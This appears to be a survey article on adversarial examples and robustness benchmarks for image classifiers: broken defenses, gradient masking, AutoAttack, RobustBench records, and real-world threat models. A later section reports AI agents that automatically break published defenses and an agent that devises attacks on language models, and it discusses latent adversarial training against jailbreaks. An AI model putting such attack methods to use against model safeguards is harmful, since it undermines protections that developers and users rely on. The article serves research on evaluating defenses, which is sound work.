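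An adaptive attack works around the rounding. It computes the label with the real rounding step, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the picture unchanged. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It helps only where the true gradient is useless, because elsewhere it replaces a good gradient with a worse one.

Carlini describes a defense whose inventors made both mistakes. A top computer security conference accepted their paper for 2024. Their test code applied BPDA to a step that did not need it, so their attack followed the wrong gradient. Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%. The inventors then added a component that rounded pixel values and tested it without BPDA. Carlini added BPDA, again by changing one line, and broke the new version too. He broke a third version by disabling a single line.

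The paper's own figures had already shown that something was wrong. It claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST with ε at 0.5. At that limit, an attacker can turn every digit into the same gray square, so no classifier can do better than about 10% across the ten classes. The paper also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one, which means the attacker could have lowered accuracy more by leaving the inputs unchanged. A paper at the previous year's conference claimed that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5, even though the maximum pixel value is 1.

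Careful researchers use such impossible results to check their own work. An attack with no limit should always succeed, since it can replace the picture with a different one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies networks for voting, reports that one network still scored 16% against a momentum attack that could change every pixel completely. The researchers concluded that the gradient was masked and worked on a stronger attack.

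### The 2017 winner against an informed attacker

The winner of the 2017 defense track failed for a simpler reason: the contest had never tested it against anyone who knew how it worked. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, explain TSAIL's method. An ordinary denoiser learns to make the cleaned picture x̂ match the original x pixel by pixel. A little noise always remains, and the classifier's layers amplify it until the label is wrong. TSAIL therefore trained the denoiser to minimize

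‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁,

where f gives the classifier's response in one of its last layers. The cleaned picture did not have to look clean as long as the classifier responded to it as it would to the original.

In the team's own tests with ε at 16/255, one version of this denoiser raised accuracy on attacked images from 14.4% to 69.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only half a point. The team called these attacks white-box but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word, because the attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the denoiser in front of it. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker who knows about it can treat it and the classifier as one network and follow the gradient through both. Athalye and Carlini broke the defense in 2018 with attacks that took the denoiser into account.

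The same gap appears in newer settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defenses for AI agents on web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defense, accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who did not know about it and 8.3% against those who did.

### A test without settings

Before AutoAttack, researchers who tested their own defense had to choose the attack's step size, number of steps and loss, and a bad choice made the defense look stronger than it was. AutoAttack sets these automatically. Its two gradient attacks shorten their steps when progress stalls, and each uses a different loss because the usual one can fail.

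For example, suppose a network gives three classes the scores 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The network converts these scores into a probability of about 67% for the first class. Now multiply every score by 100. The network gives every picture the same label as before, so it is no more robust, but its reported probability is now almost exactly 100%. The usual loss is then nearly flat, and its gradient almost vanishes. The other loss divides the correct class's lead over its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

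(2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = 0.5 and (200 − 100) / (200 − 0) = 0.5.

The factor of 100 cancels out, so making a network more confident is not enough to protect it from this attack. Square Attack tries random changes to square blocks of pixels and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients cannot misdirect its search.

Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack lowered almost all the published scores that researchers retested with it. Tests that use a single attack still overstate how robust defenses are. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method scores 51.31% under 50 steps of projected gradient descent but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

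Stronger attacks now find few additional failures in adversarially trained models. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), an enlarged AutoAttack used over five times the compute but raised the attack's success by only 0.08%. A newer attack in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) lowered the scores of leading ImageNet models by at most 0.06 points. This agreement is some evidence that the scores are accurate, but not proof, because the attacks have much in common. AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of defenses that adapt during classification. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found two such defenses on which a black-box attack did more damage than AutoAttack, a sign of gradient masking. RobustBench's entry conditions exclude many defenses of this kind.

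### From 45% to 75%

The table lists the best scores on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, omitting the records between the first row and 2023. The first score is the 2017 network's remaining accuracy on the CIFAR-10 challenge's leaderboard in August 2018, and the others were measured with AutoAttack.

| Date | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.71% | Adversarial training with a multi-step attack |
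| 2023 | 70.69% | Training on high-quality computer-generated pictures |
| 2023 | 71.07% | A modified network design |
| April 2024 | 73.71% | More generated pictures and a better balance of data and model size |
| June 2024 | 75.28% | A filter added after training |

An attacker limited to changes within the norm ball could fool the 2017 network on 55% of pictures and the 2024 record holder on 25%. All these models use the same basic method, adversarial training, and most of the later gains came from increasing resources such as training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and the model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 also used 300 million generated ones, or 6,000 for every real one.

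Size only partly explained their record. They found that the previous leaders' networks were too large for the amount of training data. With the same computing budget as the 70.69% model, a network less than a third as large reached 71.59% because it trained on more images. Another network, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7%.

The last step in the table is less certain. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took the 73.71% model and added a filter before each activation function, the simple operation that a network applies to the signals inside it. If a signal is close to its average over the training data, the filter replaces it with that average:

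a′ = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a′ = a otherwise.

Here μ is the signal's average, σ is its standard deviation and α is a setting that the team chose by trying several values. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information for the network but can be exploited by attackers. But the gradient is zero inside the filtered range, as it is with rounding. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter masks the gradient and that this could explain its success against white-box attacks. They add that it also helped against black-box attacks and that their own adaptive attack lowered the score only slightly. Still, 73.71% is the safer figure, because inventors have often overestimated their own defenses.

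On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the same filter raised the record from 59.56%, set by a 2023 model, to 62.12%. The 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel counted average 46.69%. Their average clean accuracy also rose, from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. The 2024 records on both data sets still stood at the time of his count in July 2026.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far the current approach could go. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, then fitted a formula to the results. If the generated pictures were as good as real ones, the loss would be

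L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and A, B, E, α and β are constants (this α has nothing to do with the filter). The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E remains however large they become, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Their record model needed a little over 10²¹, about a billion times fewer.

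Extrapolating by a factor of a billion is risky, and the formula covers one type of network on one data set. But people also seem to reach a limit near 90%. On the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network, the three team members were on average 25 percentage points less accurate than on the unaltered versions. If people would label the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, compared with 85.31% for GPT-4.

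In 39% of the invalid pictures, whose original labels no longer fit, the attack had changed the image to show a recognizable object of the wrong class, and most of the three participants made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid pictures, a large gap remains, with people at 96.46% accuracy and the network at 79.49%. This comparison favors people, however, because the attacks targeted the network, not the participants.

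### Proven robustness

Networks built for certification can guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter its label, but they score lower. Many of them limit how fast their output can change. If a change of size r in the image can shrink the top class's lead by at most K · r, then no change smaller than m/K can alter the label when the lead is m.

*LipShiFT* (2025) compares several such networks on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 36/255, or about 0.14. One of them, CPL XL, labels 78.5% of clean pictures correctly and 71.3% under AutoAttack. LipShiFT's own basic network reaches 71.8% and 65.0%, and the paper acknowledges that the best rival design is better. Certified accuracy, the share of pictures with a proof, cannot exceed accuracy under attack, so it is at most 71.3% for CPL XL and 65.0% for LipShiFT's network. RobustBench's L2 record, which comes without a proof, is 87.28% at a limit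 more than three times as large (0.5).

### AI systems that break defenses

Human attackers do not have time to test every defense, so researchers have started to automate the work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the code of a defense, 1,000 pictures and the usual L∞ limit. An agent succeeded if its altered pictures cut the defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the originals. Their benchmark contains 51 implementations of real defenses and 24 that experts rewrote as teaching exercises. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer results in the conference version. The table shows the share of defenses that each system broke.

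| System | Exercises | Real defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The low scores on real defenses reflect the state of the code more than the robustness of the defenses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in a usable form, obtained a gradient from 22 and broke 11. In the first round of tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of the software library TensorFlow. These results date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so today's agents would probably do better. In a related approach, *Claudini* (2026) has an AI agent devise new algorithms for attacking language models.

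This kind of automation depends on exact rules, which let an agent try an attack, see the score and improve the attack without a human judge.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the exact rules worked because they exposed false claims that vaguer rules would have hidden. The best evidence is the gray square, which let Carlini show that a score was impossible before running any code. But exact rules did not stop reviewers at a leading conference from accepting impossible numbers two years in a row, and the 2017 competition gave first prize to a defense that failed against an informed attacker, even though everyone had kept to the same ε.

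In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues similarly argue that adversarial research on images wasted years despite having clear threat models. They think researchers chased better benchmark numbers without testing them rigorously. Later evaluations often broke defenses with standard attacks that already existed when the defenses came out. Schwinn and colleagues therefore want to keep goals clear, with better tests and more standardized benchmarks.

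RobustBench supports their diagnosis. It kept the norm-bounded threat model but tested defenses with a better attack, and its leading scores have since been stable. The better attack is only part of the reason, because RobustBench's entry conditions also keep out the defenses that are hardest to test.

The other reading is that researchers spent years raising a score that few people need. Carlini writes that the field is in "a mid-life crisis of sorts", because it still has not solved its toy problems and now has to deal with harder ones that affect real systems. Goodfellow's break-even rate, the share of images attackers must supply before the robust model is the better choice, gives a rough idea of how much the gains matter. The 2017 network gave up 7.9 points of clean accuracy and gained 44.7 points under attack, assuming that an undefended network scores about zero, so its break-even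 rate was 15%. The 2024 record holder gives up 5.9 points compared with the best conventional model and gains 75.3, which lowers the rate to about 7%. On ImageNet, where the robust model gives up 12.2 points and gains 62.1, the rate is still 16%.

The progress was therefore real, but most products meet attackers far less often than that.

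## Does robustness to small perturbations carry over to other attacks?

Robustness gains inside the norm ball would matter more if they also protected models against attacks outside it. Goodfellow originally hoped that work on the toy problem would lead to this broader protection, but in 2018 Gilmer and colleagues wrote that the best solutions "seem not to generalize to other threat models". Results since then have been more mixed and depend heavily on the data set. A robust model may do badly against a new kind of attack and still do better than an undefended one, so the most useful experiments test both models.

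### Painted backgrounds and random lines

Gilmer and colleagues tested the network from the MNIST challenge, which nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. They had in mind a realistic attacker who wants to post compromising pictures of a particular person and has to get them past an automatic filter. The pictures must still clearly show that person but may look odd in other ways. For MNIST, the equivalent rule is that people can still read the original digit.

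The first attack changed only the background. It left alone every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of one, and could set the rest to any value. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. A larger ε would not have helped, because these changes are large in every Lp norm, and a ball big enough to contain them would also contain pictures of other digits.

The other attack drew a straight line at a random angle across the picture and checked whether the network made a mistake. If not, it tried another line. The median number of tries was six. The attack requires no gradients, training data or knowledge of the network.

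Neither result surprised the team, since Mądry and colleagues had trained the network only against changes of up to 0.3. The tests show that a network can have a nearly unbeatable score against bounded changes without reading digits robustly. They don't establish whether adversarial training made the network better or worse than an ordinary one against the attacks tested.

### From one norm to another

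A milder test keeps the attacker's changes small but measures their size differently. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the same MNIST network without the L∞ rule, which they called an unrealistic constraint. Their attack penalized the L1 size of the change, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, which favors large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. They computed the altered images on three undefended networks and then used them against the defended one.

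One version fooled the defended network on 94.5% of 1,000 digits. Its changes had an average L1 size of 34, and the most-changed pixel typically moved almost all the way from black to white. An ordinary L∞ attack needed an ε of 0.8 and an average L1 size of 270 to reach 99.9%, and its pictures looked far noisier to Sharma and Chen, who judged by eye. But the first attack's changes had an average L2 size of 4.2, which is larger than the gap of 2.83 between Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9, so some of the altered digits may have been hard for people to read too.

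In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh ran a more controlled comparison. They trained networks against perturbations bounded in one or several norms and tested each network on 1,000 images, with several attacks per norm. On MNIST, the perturbation limits were 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 (enough to turn ten black pixels white) and 2 in L2. On CIFAR-10, they were 4/255 in L∞ and about 7.8 in L1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

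| Network | Clean | L∞ | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| MNIST, trained on L∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| MNIST, trained on all three | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, trained on both | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | not tested |

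On MNIST, training against L∞ attacks gave essentially no protection against attacks in the other norms. On CIFAR-10, it gave some protection, and training against L1 attacks protected against L∞ attacks much better than L∞ training protected against L1 attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh found the reason for the MNIST failure in the network's first layer. Training had reduced most of that layer to almost nothing and left three filters that act as thresholds. Two of them output a multiple of

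max(0, v − 0.3),

where v is a pixel's brightness, and the third does the same with 0.7. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. If an L∞ attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, these filters still output zero. Someone who draws a white line sets the pixel to 1, and the filters respond fully. The network had learned a trick that fits this data set and this ε. The same trick probably explains why painted backgrounds and random lines worked so well.

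The thresholds also mask gradients. While a pixel stays below 0.3, changing it slightly has no effect on these filters, so the gradient gives no information about which pixels to push further. Against projected gradient descent in L2, the network kept 78.1% accuracy, more than a network trained on L2 attacks. A gradient-free attack reduced its accuracy to 14.0%. Testing with gradient attacks alone would have made L∞ robustness appear to carry over very well.

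Training on all three norms helped, but the resulting network withstood every attack on only 52.4% of digits. Tramèr and Boneh proved that some conflict between norms is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. In this task, a classifier guesses a label y, either +1 or −1, from one strong clue that usually equals y and many weak clues. Each weak clue is a noisy number with an average of ηy, where η is tiny.

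- An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can spend it all on the strong clue and reverse its sign.
- An L∞ attacker with a limit of 2η can hardly affect the strong clue but can shift every weak clue, so that their average becomes −ηy.

When y is +1, the L∞ attack leaves the strong clue pointing to +1 and the weak ones to −1. When y is −1, the L1 attack produces the same combination. The classifier receives the same input in both cases, so any answer it gives is wrong in one of them, and its average accuracy over the two attacks cannot exceed 50%.

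The conflict is milder on real pictures, where it seems to reduce robustness to both attacks without preventing it. The CIFAR-10 network trained on both norms withstood both attacks on 61.1% of pictures, about five points below what two specialized networks suggest is possible.

### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested attacks that rotate and shift a picture instead of altering its pixel values. The attacker could rotate it by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels in each direction. The team tried 31 angles and 25 shifts, or 775 combinations per picture, and counted a picture as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

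| Network | Clean | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained on L∞ | 98.7% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ | 80.2% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, L∞ training made the network clearly less robust to shifts and rotations, with almost all of the loss coming from shifts. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained network did slightly better than the standard one against shifts and rotations combined, but slightly worse against either alone, partly because its clean accuracy was lower. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that L∞ robustness and robustness to shifts and rotations are largely independent.

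Gradient search, the usual tool for testing robustness, also worked poorly on rotations and shifts. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a gradient search for the worst rotation and shift left accuracy at 62.7%, while ten random tries reduced it to 20.1% and the full search to 2.8%. Many local peaks in the loss trap the gradient search before it finds the worst combination.

The idea of training on attacks did carry over. When the team generated ten random rotations and shifts of each training picture and trained on the worst one, accuracy against the full search rose to 97.3% on MNIST and 69.2% on CIFAR-10. But defenders can't train on attacks nobody has thought of, and even mixtures of familiar ones can lower accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on both L∞ changes and rotations with shifts. It scored 65.7% against an attacker who could use either, but 56.0% against one who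 could divide the budget between them, for example with half the rotation and half the noise.

### Models that ignore too much

In all these experiments, the network changes its answer when it should not. A network can also make the opposite mistake and keep its answer when the picture now shows something else. Researchers call this excessive invariance, or over-stability, and training inside a norm ball can encourage it.

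Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which changing 20 of an MNIST picture's 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Suppose a defender promises that no change to 25 pixels or fewer will ever alter the network's label. To keep the promise, the network has to call this 5 a 3. A limit of 15 pixels avoids that mistake but promises nothing about 30 stray dots in the corners, which would not confuse anyone. The right limit for a picture x therefore depends on the smallest change that gives it a new class in people's eyes:

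ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : people give x + δ a different label }.

For this 3, ε* is at most 20 pixels. A network that is robust up to a limit above ε*(x) must make a mistake near x, and a limit below ε*(x) leaves some harmless changes uncovered. Contests and leaderboards use one ε for a whole data set, so it has to stay below the smallest ε*(x) in the set, which makes it too small for most of the other pictures. The values vary a good deal on MNIST. The team's algorithm changed the class of 55 digits out of 100, and half of those took 25 pixels or fewer.

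This suggests that before fixing ε, organizers should ask people to label pictures at the edge of the ball. These should include pictures deliberately pushed toward another class, because random noise of the same size is too easy a check.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether robust training makes over-stability worse. They took the altered digits that people gave a new label and counted how often each network chose the same label as the people did.

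| Type of change | Undefended network | Network trained on L∞ at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (L0) | 80% | 56% |
| L∞, up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| L∞, up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% |

Only the changes in the middle row stay within the limit the trained network had trained for. The comparison also uses a few dozen pictures at most, and its result depends on the choice of undefended network. In the team's earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, the undefended network also got all the L∞ pictures wrong, and its 54% accuracy on the L0 pictures was no better than the L∞-trained network's 56%.

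A further experiment is more persuasive because it varied only the training. In a series of networks trained with ε between 0 and 0.4, agreement with people fell as ε rose. Even networks trained with ε below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. A small ε therefore makes over-stability milder but may not remove it.

The network with a proof of robustness at 0.4 is the extreme case. On the 100 pictures that the algorithm had altered, its label matched the original 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. Sharma and Chen had been unable to train the MNIST challenge network at 0.4. Its accuracy fell to 11.35%, the same as labelling every picture "1". They thought this understandable, since changes of that size are plainly visible. Later methods could train networks at 0.4, but a robustness score at that size rewards keeping the original label even when people would label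 the altered picture differently.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that such a network can still do well on ordinary test pictures because MNIST is so tidy. Its digits are centered, upright and almost purely black and white, so crude features can predict the label. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this data set and survives L∞ changes of 0.4, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training removed some of these shortcuts and brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained with a large ε still did worse than an undefended one.

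For color images, over-stability was mostly a prediction in 2020, because no network resisted large enough changes for it to matter much. But images that would trigger it exist. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also cite an L∞ change of 16/255, the largest limit in the 2017 competition, that made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and both are ImageNet classes. The usual limits of 4/255 and 8/255 leave a larger safety margin, but raising them as defenses improve would eliminate it.

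### Attacks that nobody trained for

The most favorable evidence for the bounded game comes from a benchmark whose creators built it to expose the game's limits. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, argued that real attackers change their methods, as online advertisers do to get past ad blockers. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, therefore tests networks on attacks that played no part in training. There are six:

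- L1 changes
- elastic warping, which bends the picture
- changes to the compressed JPEG version of the picture
- fog
- snow
- Gabor noise, a pattern of stripes and ripples

All six attacks search for the most damaging version of their distortion. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and a light snowfall optimized this way does more harm than heavy random snow.

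Attacks differ in strength, so raw accuracies would be hard to compare. Kang and colleagues therefore divide a network's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training against that same attack can achieve, after adding up both over six strengths:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies).

If a network averages 30% in fog and the best fog-trained network averages 60%, its score for fog is 50. The benchmark averages the scores for the six attacks. Testing at several strengths matters because one network trained on L2 changes seemed to resist mild warping but failed when the warping got stronger.

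The team trained its networks on 100 of the ImageNet classes. The limits below use the usual scale, where 255/255 is the full brightness range.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Score against the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
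| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defenses provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That is fair in absolute terms, since a score of 42.3 means that the network is less than half as good as networks prepared for each attack. But the score is also three times that of the undefended network, and clean accuracy fell by less than three points. Training inside a small L∞ ball gave substantial protection against fog, snow and other changes that the training did not cover.

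Raising ε from 4/255 to 8/255 increased the L∞ score by ten points and lowered clean accuracy by four points, but did not improve protection against the unseen attacks. Beyond 8/255, the unseen score fell while the L∞ score kept rising up to 16/255. A contest at a large ε would therefore have rewarded changes that made networks worse on the other measures. RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, 4/255, happens to be where protection against unseen attacks peaked.

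The choice of norm also mattered. The best L2-trained network beat every L∞-trained one on the unseen attacks by more than eight points, although its clean accuracy was lower than that of the networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255. An earlier paper by the same team, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), had already suggested that L2 training might be the better default. The 2017 contests and most RobustBench entries used L∞, so the critics have a case here that convention led researchers to focus on the less useful norm. Moving away from norms doesn't guarantee improvement, however, since the 2019 paper also found that training against elastic warping carried over poorly and sometimes made networks more vulnerable to other attacks.

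Another approach keeps the ball but measures distance differently. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two pictures instead of their pixel values. It trains a classifier against changes that are small by this measure, and reports that the defense generalizes to kinds of attack not used in training. We would expect this if the ball covers more of the changes people overlook. The ball still doesn't cover a painted background or a conspicuous line, and an attacker may be able to fool the measuring network along with the classifier, as Mangal and colleagues warned about networks used this way.

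Robustness transferred to other attacks much better on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even though networks had the highest robust accuracy on MNIST. Networks could easily score high on MNIST by exploiting features of the data that no other attack preserves. Color photographs offer fewer such shortcuts, which may be why training on them produced more general robustness.

### The same recipe inside a language model

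Researchers also use adversarial training on language models, where pixel norms have no direct counterpart. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and changing just one can reverse a sentence's meaning. Latent adversarial training avoids this problem by perturbing the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing a text. The method otherwise follows that of Mądry and colleagues, but replaces the correct label with the response developers want, such as refusing a dangerous request.

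Here developers use the ball of perturbed activations in the hope that a model that behaves well throughout it will also resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers have forbidden. The ball does not describe an attacker, because someone who types a prompt cannot set the activations directly. The entire purpose of the method is therefore to produce robustness that carries over to jailbreaks, and only tests with prompts that people or programs write can measure whether it does.

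## What real attackers do

Critics who call the contests' rules unrealistic may mean any of three things:

- The attacker has the wrong constraint, because real attackers need not stay inside a norm ball.
- The attacker knows too much, such as the model's weights.
- The attacker faces a model on its own, when real attackers have to get past a whole system.

Each complaint needs its own evidence, and they don't apply equally to every contest. The NIPS 2017 competition gave attackers no access to the defenses, so the complaint that attackers know too much doesn't fit it, but it did use norm limits and standalone models. All three complaints can be made against RobustBench.

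### How phishers get past a commercial filter

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) looked for evidence that anyone outside research uses gradients to attack machine learning. Its six authors, four of whom worked in industry, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

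Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages, which experts had to check by hand. The researchers report that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, phishers had used simple, decades-old tactics that still worked, and nothing suggested that anyone had computed a gradient.

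This is good evidence about common practice, but the sample could easily have missed a skilled attacker because it contained only pages that left the detector unsure. A strong attack makes a detector confident in the wrong answer, so its pages would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for forensic methods to detect such attacks.

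Their explanation for the missing gradients is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. They quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious marks in common, not computing an adversarial example.

Simple tactics do not always work, though. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) reports that simple changes other researchers had tried, such as adding internal links or shortening web addresses, had little effect on phishing detectors and sometimes made a page look more suspicious. An algorithm that chose changes to a page's code without using the detector's gradients needed only 30 queries to defeat the best detectors in the research literature, and the page still looked and worked as before. Phishers could therefore gain from optimization without the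 white-box access that gradient attacks need, but this laboratory result is not evidence that they use it.

### How much attackers know

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, about half of whom had models in production. The 43 questions included whether outsiders could see the model, its training data and its outputs, and how many inputs they could submit.

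Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access that a white-box evasion attack needs. A black-box attack was possible for 34.6%. Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that published black-box attacks need:

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
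| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need a number of queries in the range that respondents reported least often, except for the highest range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. But the mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works where the limit is higher or there is none. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, the number the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge allowed per image.

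The survey covers only the access that practitioners knowingly grant, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater. For instance, almost half of the respondents started from a model that someone else had built and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can study it and develop attacks that may also work on the retrained one. The results concern access, not the size of changes to inputs, so they support the complaint about attackers' knowledge but are not evidence for or against norm bounds.

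Supporters of white-box tests do not usually claim that real attackers have white-box access. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) studies network intrusion detection systems and calls white-box access to them "highly unrealistic" because outsiders can neither see nor query them. elShehaby and Matrawy assume this access anyway, reasoning that a defense that survives the strongest attacker should also survive weaker ones.

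That reasoning covers the attacker's knowledge, since assuming more of it makes a test harder. It doesn't extend to the constraint, because a test with the wrong constraint measures something else. Their systems describe traffic with 123 features, some of which are yes-or-no facts such as whether a connection uses a certain protocol. A small ε lets an attacker change "no" from 0 to 0.1, a value no possible traffic could have, but doesn't let the attacker switch to another protocol, which a real intruder might be able to do.

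Papers use labels such as "black-box" inconsistently, which causes confusion. Apruzzese and colleagues found that a "black-box" attacker had no substitute data to train on in one paper but had ready-made models for the same task in another. They also found that an attacker who knew everything about the model except its training data was "white-box" in one paper and "gray-box" in another.

### Models inside larger systems

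Facebook's spam detection, one of the case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues, has four layers. The first layers stop attacks that rely on volume, including those that send many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, and its response depends on several layers, so spammers can't easily tell how a particular model classified their message. An attack that needs one model's own output for 1,000 queries would have trouble getting it.

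*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes weaknesses in deployed Microsoft systems with millions of users, to which the researchers had full access. The weaknesses often lay in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, and more accurate models would not have fixed these faults. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, for example, later models had to process data they were not built for.

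They also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew every component and all the model's parameters. They therefore suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. A leaderboard cannot reward this defense because it gives the attacker unlimited attempts.

Evtimov and colleagues agree with Gilmer and colleagues about the norm ball. Both groups argue that most of the attackers who mattered could not make tiny changes to a model's input, and that nothing would have limited them to tiny changes if they could. Evtimov and colleagues partly blame the habit of benchmarking. Shared tasks had worked so well elsewhere in machine learning that researchers often treated security as a matter of raising robust accuracy, and ran competitions like the one in 2017 to raise it.

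Research papers rarely study whole systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from the four leading computer security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning. Three gave the cost of an attack or defense in dollars, and none counted the human work involved. Real systems are hard to obtain, which explains much of this. The contests can't be the only cause, since these papers come from security conferences rather than the machine-learning conferences that hosted the contests.

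### Attacks on record

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) re-examined eight supposedly real attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. It counted an attack as real only if someone carried it out with malicious intent and outside academia.

| Case | Who did it | Remedy that Raff and colleagues suggest |
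|---|---|---|
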